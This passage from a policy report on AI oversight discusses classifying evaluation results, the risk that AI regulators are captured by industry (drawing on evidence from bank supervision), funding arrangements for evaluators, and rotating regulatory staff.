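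National security adds another barrier. Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing results into unclassified ratings for the public, confidential findings for the developer and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want these categories settled before testing begins, because secrecy tends to expand when nobody has defined its limits.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when officials come to serve the industry they oversee instead of the public. It can happen without bribes if an official depends on a company for information, hopes to work there, or spends so much time with its staff that she starts to see problems their way.

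Banking offers some evidence of this. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study its supervision. His 2009 report described excessive deference to banks, and one employee told him that capture had set in within weeks of starting the job. A 2014 study by Sumit Agarwal and three other economists found that when state and federal regulators took turns examining the same banks, the federal regulators lowered ratings almost twice as often. The economists linked the states' leniency to concern for local economies and, to some extent, to fewer resources, but found no evidence that officials were lenient because they wanted jobs at banks.

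Industry funding can create the same problem. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, through which the brokerage industry funds its own oversight. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that pay their own evaluators to the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. They would allow no industry money for writing safety standards but would let developers pay for shared testing tools. Public-interest institutions would evaluate the models under agreements that tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, so that developers couldn't quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

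Taxpayers fund AISI, so it depends on developers mainly for access. A legal right to test models would reduce that dependence and make AISI freer to publish an unfavourable report. It would not help with recruitment, since a new regulator would also need people who have worked at the companies it oversees. However, former employees don't necessarily remain loyal. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026, says that many AISI staff took a pay cut to join and that many privately want more government intervention. The article favours AISI and does not name these staff, but its account is a reminder that insiders may know exactly why their old employer needs oversight.

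A separate regulator would face more pressure than AISI does, because stopping a launch could cost a developer far more than a critical report would. The NRC has long limited how many years an inspector can stay at one plant, and an AI regulator could similarly rotate its staff between developers. It would lose some knowledge of how a company works with each move, which matters more when only a few dozen people can do the job.
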